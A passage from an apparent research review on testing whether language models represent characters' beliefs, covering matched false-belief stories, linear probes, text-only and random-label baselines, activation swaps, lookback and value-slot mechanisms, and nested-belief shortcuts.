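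*Video-Only ToM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses videos of everyday activities filmed from the camera wearer's point of view, with multiple-choice questions about that person's goals, beliefs and next actions. One set of probes distinguishes correct from incorrect answers for the same video, and another distinguishes clean videos from ones altered to mislead the model. The study has no matched true-belief and false-belief stories. High accuracy would show that a head encodes which answer fits, but this might depend on how plausible the answer sounds.

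### Telltale phrases in newer text-only work

Newer text-only studies have mostly moved away from plain belief probes, but some of their controls would improve such probes. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* looks for small sets of directions in the activations that control the answer when swapped between stories. In these stories, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol "sees Anna but not Ben", or the reverse. Both versions contain "sees" and "not", so the presence of "not" can't be used to tell them apart.

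One model with 3 billion parameters failed the study's check for repeating the last colour. It got 87% right overall but scored 28 points higher with one order than the other. Three models with 7 billion parameters did well with either order. However, all the inferred beliefs depend on sight, and the study uses only a small number of templates, a limitation stated in the paper.

*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) adds a control from brain research. To find the parts of a model that respond to mental states, it compares false-belief stories with stories about outdated photographs, which misrepresent the present but don't involve a belief. If a protagonist probe responded the same way to Noor's false belief and to an old photograph of her pitcher, it would be detecting outdated information in general. None of the belief probes described above was tested with this control.

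*MuSeToM* (2026) is a set of stories in which a sensory cue, such as a sight or a smell, may or may not change a character's belief. To measure how much the wording alone reveals, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the words of 1,489 cues, without the stories, and kept all the cues from one story on the same side of the train-test split. It distinguished cues that change a belief from similar ones that don't with 67.8% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, where guessing gives 50%. With only the cue's length, its source and the sense involved, accuracy was 60.7%. In the Noor pair, the word "not" always reveals the answer.

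The table compares the studies on the points that matter most for shortcuts.

| Study | Cue that separates true from false belief | Material shared by training and test | Telling or transparency tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | "sees" or "does not see"; in ToMi, who "exited" and when | same story template; possibly both stories of a pair | no |
| Bortoletto and colleagues | "sees" or "does not see" | same story template; possibly both stories of a pair | no |
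| Li and colleagues | a closed door and a masked view | 27 maps for all stories | no |
| *CARD* | where the protagonist stands | same family of layouts, different scenarios | not in its belief layouts |
| Liu and colleagues | no matched belief stories | same kinds of question | no |
| *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* | whose action the character sees | same few templates, different items | no |

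In all the matched stories, whether the protagonist perceives the event as it happens determines what they believe. The probes' accuracy supports the claim that some models combine this information with the facts of the story in a form a linear probe can read. It does not yet show whether the models represent the belief itself or only whether the protagonist perceived the event, because no probe has been trained or tested on a story in which someone misses the event and learns of it later.

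## Testing a belief probe with matched stories

Researchers can fill this gap by training a probe on stories in which John is present or absent, then testing it on stories in which he is away but may learn of the move in another way, such as hearing about it later. These stories are easy to write. In the table, "established" means that researchers already take the step when testing probes, and "proposed" means that apparently no published study of a belief probe has included it.

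| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Use the content of the belief as the target | established |
| 2. Keep all versions of a scenario on one side of the train–test split | established |
| 3. Train on presence and absence, then test on telling, reading and authorship | proposed |
| 4. Read activations at several tokens, including one where the next word is not the belief answer | proposed |
| 5. Score pairs as well as single stories | established for models' answers, proposed for belief probes |
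| 6. Compare the probe with text-only baselines, an untrained network and random labels | established |
| 7. Test the probe on twin stories about an outdated record | proposed, though researchers have used such stories to find relevant parts of a model |
| 8. After a failure, check that the probe could have succeeded | established for other probes |

### Target, stories and split

The probe's target is where John thinks the cat is, coded as +1 for "basket" and −1 for "box". "John's belief is false" would be a poor target because in the training stories his belief is false exactly when he is absent, so the probe could succeed just by detecting his absence. The same problem arises if each scenario has its own containers and the researcher codes the answer as "starting place" or "final place". It is safer to use the same two containers throughout and vary the people, objects and rooms.

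In each pair below, the cat starts in the basket and Mark moves it to the box. Both containers have lids, and John trusts Mark. Each story also has a reversed copy with the containers swapped.

| Used for | John believes "basket" | John believes "box" |
|---|---|---|
| Training | John leaves before the move | John leaves after the move |
| Testing: telling | John is away, and Mark phones Anna to say where the cat is | John is away, and Mark phones John to say where the cat is |
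| Testing: reading | John comes home to a note on the box saying that the cat is inside, but he cannot read | The same, but he can read |
| Testing: authorship | John comes home to such a note, which he wrote himself last week | John comes home to such a note, which Mark wrote today |

In Ullman's story, Sam cannot read, so she has no definite belief. Here John already has a belief, and reading the note would change it, so both stories have a clear answer. Researchers should still drop any item that people disagree about.

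The test set also needs answer-preserving pairs, for example with John renamed or an irrelevant sentence added.

All versions of a scenario must stay on the same side of the train-test split, or the probe can memorise details of the scenario. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probed for properties that affect blame, such as whether someone could have foreseen an outcome. They used a stricter split, training on seven of their eight types of constructed story and testing on the remaining one, with each type held out in turn. They also trained separate probes for Chinese and English, so that no test story was a translation of a training story.

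The choice of layer also belongs on the training side, where *CARD* made its choice of attention heads.

### Where to read the activations

Researchers often read a model's activations at the last token before the answer. Those activations must contain whatever the model needs to produce the next word, so a probe that detects "basket" after "John will look for the cat in the" may be detecting only that word and not a representation of John's belief.

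Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, measured this effect on puzzles that models solved by writing out their reasoning. Just before a model first mentioned a wrong candidate, one probe predicted that candidate and another predicted the model's final answer. With Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, the probe for the wrong candidate was right 96.6% of the time. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with about 19% for guessing. Accuracy for the final answer rose as the model approached its conclusion, from 18% sixteen tokens before the model wrote the answer to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. Two tokens after the answer, accuracy was back at 39%.

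The same researchers found a counterexample. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice questions, a probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, compared with 23 for a probe for the next option mentioned. The final answer was readable even before the model had mentioned any option. The model, task and type of probe all differed from the first experiment, so Han and colleagues cannot tell which difference reversed the result, and a belief probe needs to be checked separately.

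Applying the probe at the end of the story, before any question, keeps it from picking up the answer the model is about to give. But the model may not work out John's belief until it is asked about it. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* describes a process like this, in which a question about a character's belief prompts models to retrieve what the character saw.

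One way to avoid both problems is to ask "Is John right about where the cat is?" The question is about John's belief, but the next word is "yes" or "no". Across the stories and their reversed copies, "yes" goes equally often with "basket" and "box", so a probe cannot identify the container from the answer. A researcher could report results at the end of the story, at the end of this question, and just before the model names a container. A model might answer "yes" or "no" without working out which container John has in mind, so a probe's failure at the end of this question alone is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent his belief.

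### Scoring a pair

For a story *x* with activations *h*(*x*), the probe's score is again *s*(*x*) = *w* · *h*(*x*) + *b*, here positive for "basket" and negative for "box". Let *x*₁ be the story in which John believes "basket" and *x*₂ the one in which he believes "box". The change across the pair is

Δ = *s*(*x*₁) − *s*(*x*₂) = *w* · (*h*(*x*₁) − *h*(*x*₂))

The constant *b* cancels out, which makes Δ useful when the test stories differ from the training stories. Suppose the mention of a phone call raises every score by 3. A pair of stories that would have scored 2 and −2 then scores 5 and 1. The probe now labels both stories "basket", but Δ is still 4, so the probe does respond to who received the call. A Δ close to zero would mean that the probe does not respond to this difference.

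Two rates summarise the verdicts alongside pair accuracy:

- correct flips = answer-changing pairs with *s*(*x*₁) > 0 and *s*(*x*₂) < 0 ÷ all answer-changing pairs
- stability = answer-preserving pairs with the same verdict on both stories ÷ all answer-preserving pairs

On answer-changing pairs, a correct flip means both verdicts are right, so the flip rate equals pair accuracy. On answer-preserving pairs, stability and pair accuracy can differ, because a probe that gives the same wrong verdict on both stories is still stable.

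A probe can score much lower on pairs than on single items. *Before the Choice* (2026) used paired versions of a planning problem. One state led towards a reward and another to a dead end, and the two states swapped roles between versions. In exploratory tests, one probe scored up to 0.82 on single items but about 0.69 in the paired design.

Versions of the same scenario are not independent, so the margin of error should depend on the number of scenarios. A common method is to resample the scenarios at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. Doing this thousands of times shows how much the score varies.

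### A probe that detects only absence

Suppose a researcher forgets to include the reversed copies, so the cat always starts in the basket. The probe learns to output +2 when John was absent for the move and −2 when he was present. The researcher tests it on 100 present/absent pairs and 100 told/not-told pairs.

| Story | Belief answer | Score | Verdict | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | basket | +2 | basket | yes |
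| Present | box | −2 | box | yes |
| Absent, not told | basket | +2 | basket | yes |
| Absent, told | box | +2 | basket | no |

The probe classifies 300 of the 400 stories correctly, or 75%. It gets both stories right in all the present/absent pairs and in none of the told/not-told pairs, so its pair accuracy is 50%. Δ is 4 for the present/absent pairs and 0 for the told/not-told pairs.

Overall pair accuracy would not be enough to identify the problem. A probe that tracked John's belief but made random errors on a quarter of all stories would also score 75% on single stories, and its pair accuracy would be

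0.75² ≈ 56%

With 200 pairs, overall scores of 50% and 56% are hard to tell apart. Scoring each group separately makes the difference clear, because the noisy probe would get about 56% in both groups, while the absence detector gets 100% in one and 0% in the other.

Adding the reversed copies lowers this probe's accuracy to 50%, because absence then occurs with "box" as often as with "basket". But a probe that used the absence rule, which combines absence with the starting place, would still score 75% on single stories and 50% on pairs.

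### Baselines that see only the text

A probe may succeed because the story's wording gives the answer away. To check, researchers train the same kind of classifier on word counts instead of activations, usually giving less weight to words that occur in most texts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also tried pairs of adjacent words and short sequences of characters. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about a model's internal information only if it beats both a text classifier of this kind and a baseline that always chooses the most common answer.

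Word counts can be hard to beat. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a method based on word counts detected toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards with scores of 0.90 to 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was worse at telling positive text from negative, scoring 0.83 against 0.97 for a method that used activations.

The training and telling stories above are designed so that word counts can't predict the answer. Each story has the same words as its reversed copy but the opposite answer, so a classifier that uses only word counts gets exactly one of the two right. Its accuracy should be exactly 50%, and any other score means the builder has made a mistake. Counts of adjacent words capture some of the word order, so they are a harder baseline to beat.

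A related baseline uses uncontextualised embeddings, the lists of numbers a model looks up for each token before any layer combines information across tokens. These embeddings carry information about what words mean, but not about the situation the story describes. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) used this baseline in *Can LLMs Introspect?* to re-examine claims that language models can report on their own internal states.

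In one of the experiments that Singh and colleagues re-examined, a model was given evidence that contradicted a fact it had learned, such as a text naming Rome as the capital of France. The original researchers used the model's activations to measure how strongly it favoured each answer, and sorted the results into three levels. They then gave the model worked examples and asked it to predict the level. Singh and colleagues trained simple probes on only the uncontextualised embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome".

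| Model and prediction | Model | Probe that sees two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, strength of the learned answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama-3-70B, strength of the contradicting answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma-3-27B, strength of the learned answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-27B, strength of the contradicting answer | 42% | 50% |

The probes never saw the contradicting text, yet they did at least as well as the models. The researchers had derived the levels from activations, but the names were enough to predict them. A belief target could have the same flaw, for example if cats were usually in baskets and keys usually in boxes.

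Unlike an average of uncontextualised embeddings, the activations of a network with random weights depend on word order. The network mixes each word with the ones before it, so its activations differ depending on whether John leaves before or after the move, even though the network is untrained. If a probe on this network passes the present/absent pairs, the probe itself may have learned the rule from word order.

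### Control tasks with random labels

A probe can score almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to recognise parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of an early language model called ELMo. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained version.

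To find out how much of this was memorisation, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the probe on those labels instead. In this control task, "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn the random labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then calculated

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

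A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26 points. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but made the probe much better at memorising. ELMo's second layer and the untrained version had similar accuracy but different selectivity (31.4 and 20.6 points).

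As with shuffled targets, no probe can predict random labels for new scenarios, so the labels must depend on something that appears in both training and test stories, such as characters' names. For example, all stories about John might be labelled "basket" and all stories about Maria "box". High accuracy would then show that the probe can identify names and has memorised their labels.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language tasks because their best solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that probes scored lower on control tasks when they read an untrained model, so control-task accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe.

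A bigger limitation for belief probes is that selectivity does not detect shortcuts. An absence detector trained without reversed copies would be highly selective, because absence predicts the real target perfectly and the random labels not at all. Its selectivity would show only that the probe had found something systematic. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in stating that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

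Shuffling all the labels is an even easier test to pass. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe for ten emotions was 63.6% accurate, but only 10.6% accurate when trained on shuffled labels. Word counts alone reached 54.6%, so most of that difference came from information available in the text.

### Twin stories without a mind

A probe that passes all these checks might still be detecting outdated information in general, which stories about old photographs can reveal.

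Zaitchik introduced this comparison in 1990, asking children where an object would appear in a photograph taken before the object was moved. In 1992, Leslie and Thaiss reported that autistic children had difficulty with false beliefs but did as well as other children on photographs and maps. In *Evidence for a Weak but Reliable Processing Advantage for False Beliefs*, Samuel, Cole and colleagues (2023) showed adults videos in which a woman put a gift in a drawer, photographed it and left, after which a man sometimes moved it. Across four experiments, the 136 adults answered questions about her false belief only 63 milliseconds faster on average than questions about the outdated photo. The researchers could not rule out that people were faster because they have had more practice reasoning about beliefs.

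*On Emergent Social World Models* used matched stories to look for the parts of language models involved in reasoning about minds. In one target story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. In a control story, a transit agency changes a bus route's departure time, but the old printed schedules are still in circulation. The researchers recorded activations at the last token before the answer and looked for individual numbers, called units, that differed reliably between target and control stories. They selected at most 1% of a model's units and set them to zero.

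Across 20 models and several sets of stories, zeroing the units that had responded to the difference reduced performance on theory-of-mind tests slightly more than zeroing an equal number of units that had not. It also reduced performance on tests of implied meaning and, in the models examined further, on tracking where objects are, so the units do not seem to be specific to minds. Some units may have responded to differences in topic, because the stories about false beliefs and outdated schedules were not matched pairs.

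Other evidence suggests that models handle beliefs much as they handle pictures and memories. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave three small models texts in which a cup had one colour in reality and another in a painting, in someone's belief, in the past or in a hypothetical situation. By swapping parts of the activations between texts, they found a small set of directions that controlled which colour a model gave. Directions learned from one kind of context also worked on the others. The average transfer was 0.71 to 0.89, on a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is the effect on the original kind of context. The texts stated the beliefs outright, so the result may not hold for beliefs that a model has to infer.

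A simple counterpart to the present/absent pair uses a wall camera that takes a picture before or after the move. The researcher applies the trained belief probe unchanged and scores its answers against what the picture shows. If the probe does equally well on beliefs and pictures, it is detecting something more general than belief. The model could still represent John's belief, since it may use the same mechanism for both.

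A single story can also test whether a probe tracks a belief or a photo. John photographs the cat in the basket, takes the photo with him and leaves. Mark moves the cat to the box and phones John to tell him. John now believes the cat is in the box, but the photo still shows it in the basket. If Mark phones Anna instead, John still believes the cat is in the basket, which matches the photo. A probe that tracks John's belief should change its output depending on whom Mark phones, while one that tracks the photo should output "basket" in both versions.

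### Comparing the probe with the model's answer

For each story, the researcher also records whether the model answers the belief question correctly.

| Model's answer | Probe's verdict | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | The model represents the belief, the probe is reading the coming word, or both rely on a shortcut |
| wrong | right | The model has the information but does not use it in its answer, or the probe relies on a shortcut |
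| right | wrong | The information is at another token or in another form, or the model used a shortcut that the probe does not detect |
| wrong | wrong | The model has not worked out the belief, the probe is reading the coming word, or the probe is looking in the wrong place |

Stories that the model gets wrong are the most useful for testing whether the probe only reads the model's upcoming answer. When a story has two containers, the probe's output must match either the model's answer or the answer that fits the character's belief, so a probe that only reads the upcoming answer would be wrong on all of these stories. Han and colleagues made a similar comparison on 102 multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-8B had answered incorrectly. Their probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, so it tracked the model's answer rather than the correct one.

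Zhu and colleagues' Mistral probe did much better on false-belief items than the model itself, which seems to show the opposite. But the probe read the activations after a statement, not after the question that the model got wrong, so the two results are not directly comparable.

Sorting these combinations by kind of story makes them more informative. If both the model and the probe pass present/absent pairs and both answer "basket" when John has heard about the move, the model has probably not updated John's belief. If the model instead answers "box" and the probe gives "basket", the probe is missing something that the model uses.

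### Why a failed probe proves little

If a model reliably answers questions about both the told and the not-told stories correctly, its activations must differ between them in a way that produces those answers. A failed probe then shows only that the difference is outside the activations the probe was applied to, or in a form the probe could not detect. The model may work out the belief only when a question requires it, or store beliefs from a phone call along a different direction from beliefs from sight.

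Information can also fade from the token that the probe reads. In Steele and colleagues' texts about two objects, activations at the mention of one object carried slightly more information about its colours than about the other object's. This advantage disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler, even though a model can still retrieve the colour from the original sentence.

Sometimes a probe fails to learn. Han and colleagues had read the upcoming word from Qwen3.5-4B with 96.6% accuracy. When they tried the same puzzles with a different type of probe, different positions and the model's reasoning mode switched on, only 2 of 12 probes for the upcoming word improved on their training data. They treated the result as missing rather than as evidence that the information was absent.

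A more flexible probe can show whether a linear one was too simple. In one test in *Refit the Probe* (2026), a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.525, no better than the linear probe's 0.560. But success with a flexible probe would be hard to interpret, because the probe could combine John's absence with the starting place and calculate the answer itself.

A positive control makes a failure more informative by showing that the same method can find the information when it is there. Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the correct answer to the activations and retrained the probe. Accuracy was 22.1% on the real activations, 97.5% with the full signal added, 31.7% with a tenth of it and 24.9% with a thirtieth. The method could therefore detect even a fairly weak signal of that kind, but the model might encode the answer in another way.

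For belief probes, stories that state the belief would be a more natural control. After the phone call, the story could add "John thinks the cat is in the box, but Anna thinks it is in the basket." Both containers appear in the sentence, so the probe has to connect the right one with John. If the probe cannot read this stated belief at the chosen token, its failure on the original told stories is very weak evidence that the model doesn't represent John's belief.

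If it can, the researcher should train a new probe on told/not-told pairs and test it on new scenarios. If the new probe succeeds, the information is present but in a form that the original probe had not learned. If the new probe also fails, the stated beliefs remain readable, and the model answers the told stories incorrectly, this is reasonable evidence that the model does not infer John's belief from the phone call. It could still represent what John wants, or beliefs that come from sight. A researcher would need similar failures across many kinds of mental state to conclude that a model has no representation of minds.

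## Swapping activations between the two stories of a pair

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but the model may not use that information to answer. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed this by training networks on tasks that did or did not require a grammatical property such as tense. Probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases.

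Activations can affect a model's answer even when probes recover little from them, and the reverse also happens. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both in vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations for the objects changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from those activations, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

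*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers split the probe into smaller features and removed some of them from the model's activations. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

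### Donor and recipient

Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by changing that information inside the model and checking whether the answer changes. In an activation swap, they copy part of the model's activations from its run on one story, the donor, into its run on another, the recipient.

The two stories of a minimal pair serve as the donor and the recipient for the swap. Suppose the cat is moved from the basket to the box in both stories, but John leaves after the move in the donor and before it in the recipient. If copying the donor's activations at one token into the recipient changes the model's answer from "basket" to "box", those activations carry information that the answer depends on. That information must come from when John left, because the stories differ in nothing else. With two unrelated stories, the swap could also carry over a different name or object.

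A swap inserts values that the model computed for another story, whereas steering adds a direction, such as the "think" vector or the weights of a belief probe, at a strength the researcher chooses.

Copying all the activations at a token transfers everything the model has stored there. For a narrower test, researchers swap only a subspace, which is a small set of directions within the activations. If *P* keeps the part of a list of activations that lies in the subspace and *I* leaves a list unchanged, the model continues from

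*h*new = *P* *h*donor + (*I* − *P*) *h*recipient

Distributed alignment search is one way to find a suitable subspace. It leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the subspace's directions until swapping activations along them produces the intended answers (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025).

### The blue cup and the red cup

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* includes a simple example:

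1. The recipient text is "Anna believes the cup is blue." Asked what Anna thinks, the model answers "blue".
2. The donor text has "red" instead of "blue".
3. The researchers run the model on both texts and copy the donor's activations in the chosen subspace into the recipient's run, at the point where the model answers.
4. The model now answers "red".

The copied activations therefore control which color the model names. They could represent Anna's belief, the color of a cup, or just the word "red" that the model is about to write, since all three would produce the same result. To rule out the last possibility, a researcher needs a swap whose predicted answer differs from the donor's.

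### Looking back for the answer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) designed such a swap in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In one of their stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what one character believes a container holds. Some versions add sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." If the character could not observe the container being filled, the correct answer is "unknown".

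Their main model was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which answered 95% of questions correctly without the sentences about observing and 92% with them. They propose that it works as follows:

1. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marker for "second drink" together with copies of the markers for Carla and the cup.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their markers reach the final token.
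4. The model matches these copies with the ones at "coffee" and retrieves the marker for "second drink".
5. It uses that marker to find the drink's name and answers "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call steps 4 and 5 lookbacks, because the model stores information at one token and retrieves it at a later one. They tested each step on 80 pairs of stories that the model answered correctly. In the first two rows below, the donor story introduces Carla first and gives her tea.

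| Activations swapped | Layers where the swap worked | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final token, after the model has retrieved the drink's name | after 56 | "coffee" becomes "tea" |
| Final token, while it holds only the drink's marker | 34–52 | "coffee" becomes "beer" |
| Drink names, using a donor with the two sentences reversed | 33–38 | "coffee" becomes "beer" |
| Characters and containers, with the drink names' activations held fixed | 20–34 | "coffee" becomes "beer" |

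The first swap worked in all 80 cases, but it may only have copied the upcoming word. The second swap is more informative because "beer" is not the answer to either story. The donor's marker means "first drink", and beer is the first drink in the recipient story. The last swap had little effect when the drink names' activations could also change. The proposed mechanism predicts this, because both sets of markers then change together and still match.

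For the sentences about observing, the character could see the other's action in the donor story but not in the recipient. Swapping activations at those sentences in layers 10–23 changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink, as did swapping them at the question and answer after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when both were swapped. Prakash and colleagues conclude that another lookback connects the question to the sentence about who can see whom. They are less sure what this lookback retrieves, but their evidence suggests it is the marker for the character who was seen.

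These results are strong evidence about how the model retrieves answers but weaker evidence about false belief. No character in these stories is mistaken, since each either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it. The prompt also includes the rule that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe, so the model may be applying that rule.

A partial replication on BigToM, which does contain false beliefs, found similar effects in similar layers. But the subspaces differed, so a direction found in one set of stories may not work in another. None of the three models tested consistently solved the version with sentences about observing when the stories had three characters and three containers.

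Longer stories may also require other mechanisms. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". With 20 such items, position accounted for only about 20% of a small Gemma model's behavior on items in the middle of the list. Models also found answers through the word in the question or through a direct pointer to the answer. The markers for "first" and "second" may therefore explain little about stories with a hundred events, such as the longest in StorySim.

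### One slot for belief and reality

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* also examines how a model keeps a belief apart from reality. It uses three short templates:

- Inferred belief: the stories in which Carol sees either Anna paint the cup blue or Ben paint it red, ending "Carol thinks the cup is"
- Stated belief: "Anna believes the cup is blue. Anna thinks the cup is"
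- Belief and reality: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The text then continues with either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

The first and third templates keep the safeguards described earlier: two colors, in random order.

The researchers first changed only the text. When Carol saw Ben instead of Anna, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 99% of 200 cases, and Mistral-7B in 99.5%. When the text stated a belief, adding a sentence after it about what someone saw left the answer unchanged in 100% of Qwen's cases and 95% of Mistral's. The models therefore used what Carol saw when they had to infer her belief, but mostly ignored what someone saw when the text stated a belief.

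They then trained one subspace to control answers about stated beliefs and another to control answers about inferred beliefs. In the models without instruction tuning, each had 74–97% of its usual effect on answers about the other kind. Stated and inferred beliefs therefore share most of the information that controls the answer.

More surprisingly, a subspace at the color word, trained to control answers about Anna's belief, had 89–95% of its usual effect on answers about the cup's real color. A subspace trained on the real color worked about as well on answers about her belief, though the figure for OLMo-2 was 85%. The researchers call this subspace a value slot because it holds a color without specifying whether the color is believed or real.

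The choice between belief and reality happens at the end of the question. To test this, the researchers took activations from a text about someone's belief about a different object in a third color, and copied part of them into a question that the model would normally answer with the cup's real color. In all 90 test items for each model, the model answered with the color Anna believed the cup to be. If the swap had copied a color, the answer would have been the third color. A similar swap from a text about reality changed belief answers to the real color.

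The researchers call these subspaces routers. The belief router had little effect when used in place of the reality router, and vice versa, so they are not just opposite settings of one mechanism. In one Qwen model, a router trained on "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced".

The router and lookback accounts are compatible. Steele and colleagues treat them as two stages of one mechanism, in which a lookback puts an inferred color into the slot and a router selects which color to report. They have not yet shown whether the router is one of the markers that Prakash and colleagues found.

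Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, found a related separation using an AI system that runs its own experiments. They gave Pythia-1B facts that conflicted with someone's stated belief. Removing one attention head reduced accuracy about the person's belief from 86% to 34%, but accuracy about the facts stayed at 71%. Removing a different group of heads reduced accuracy about the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy about the belief to 100%. The second result could be copying, because a model that always repeats the stated belief would produce the same pattern.

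### What this means for a belief probe

Suppose a probe reads "blue" from the color word in "Anna believes the cup is blue." If it reads the value slot, it has found the content of Anna's belief but nothing that marks it as a belief, so it should also read "red" from "In reality the cup is red."

A probe can also distinguish belief from reality at a token where the model does not use that distinction. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe at the color word distinguished belief sentences from reality sentences with 100% accuracy in layers 1–28. But the value slot at that word, which controlled the answer, worked almost identically for belief and reality.

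Researchers can test a belief probe directly by swapping along its weights *w*:

*h*new = *h*recipient + [(*w* · *h*donor − *w* · *h*recipient) / (*w* · *w*)] *w*

This gives the recipient exactly the donor's probe score. If John has heard about the move in the donor story but not in the recipient, the probe will now classify the recipient as it classifies the donor. If the model still answers "basket", changing this direction at this token is not enough to change its answer. The model could still represent John's belief elsewhere, or have a second copy of this representation that it uses when the first is changed.

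### When a swap creates its own effect

A successful swap can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that it can activate a pathway the model does not normally use. A small example shows how. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers:

- The first is 1 in the donor and −1 in the recipient, but has no effect on the answer.
- The second is 0 in both stories, but would change the answer if it became 1.

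Neither number explains why the model normally answers the two stories differently. But swapping along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 changes the recipient to

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, so the answer changes. A search for a subspace that changes the answer could select this direction even though the model never uses it that way.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a broader objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They prove that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently flexible method can match any neural network to any algorithm. A match is therefore informative only if there are limits on how the method can transform the activations.

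The value-slot study addresses this by allowing only linear subspaces and comparing each with a random one. The study also removed the routers in runs without a swap. In OLMo-2, removing the belief router cut accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality router cut accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

This makes an artifact less likely, but removal has a similar weakness. In the two-number example, removing the diagonal direction changes the recipient from (−1, 0) to (−½, ½), which also activates the unused pathway. Better evidence against an artifact is that subspaces trained for one purpose also worked for others. Makelov and colleagues also argue that activations of the kind used here, which every layer reads from and adds to, are less prone to the illusion.

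The study also has more practical limits. It uses few templates and covers only models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. In Qwen, adding the belief router to a question the model already answered with the belief sometimes disrupted the answer, which suggests that the swap created unusual activations. The questions are also only about what someone thinks, not what they will do. In a separate task, Steele and colleagues found that the color a model reports and the color it uses for further reasoning can depend on different subspaces. A swap that changes a model's answer about where John thinks the cat is might therefore not change its prediction of where he will look.

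### Beliefs about beliefs

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) applies similar methods to nested beliefs, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched the last move together, that one event determines the belief at every level, and the answer is where the cake is. The paper therefore counts how many different events the levels depend on. By this measure, only 2.5% of the four-level questions in Hi-ToM need four events.

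They wrote new stories in which each level depends on a different event. Without extended reasoning, four commercial models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5% on one-level questions and 20.0% on four-level ones. With extended reasoning, the four-level average rose to 60.5%. Twenty people who could not reread the stories also scored low on the four-level questions, at 6.7%.

Even these questions can have answers that a simpler rule gives by coincidence. You and colleagues call a question shortcut-solvable if its answer matches the real location, the first or last person's own belief, or the answer to a shorter version of the question. The others are shortcut-resistant. On questions with at least two levels, two open models did much better when a shortcut worked:

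| Model | Shortcut-solvable | Shortcut-resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 64% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 56% | 10% |

You and colleagues tested which paragraphs the answers depended on by blocking the models' access to each paragraph in turn while they answered. For correct answers, blocking the paragraph that settled the full question typically reduced the answer's probability by a factor of about 18 million in Gemma and 180,000 in Qwen. Blocking paragraphs that settled only shorter versions of the question had much less effect.

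Many wrong answers were correct for a shorter version of the question. For these answers, hiding the paragraph that settled the shorter version had the largest effect in 81% of Gemma's cases and 90% of Qwen's. Hiding the paragraph that settled the full question made almost no difference. The models were therefore using evidence about the wrong person's perspective rather than just guessing.

You et al. also swapped activations between pairs of three-level questions that differed in one name. Information about that person moved directly from the name to the final token, at similar layers for all three name positions. Swapping at the other names had little effect, so they found little evidence that the model worked through the people one after another. They note that the model could still form intermediate representations of nested beliefs that these swaps did not detect.

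### Changes that swaps have not tested

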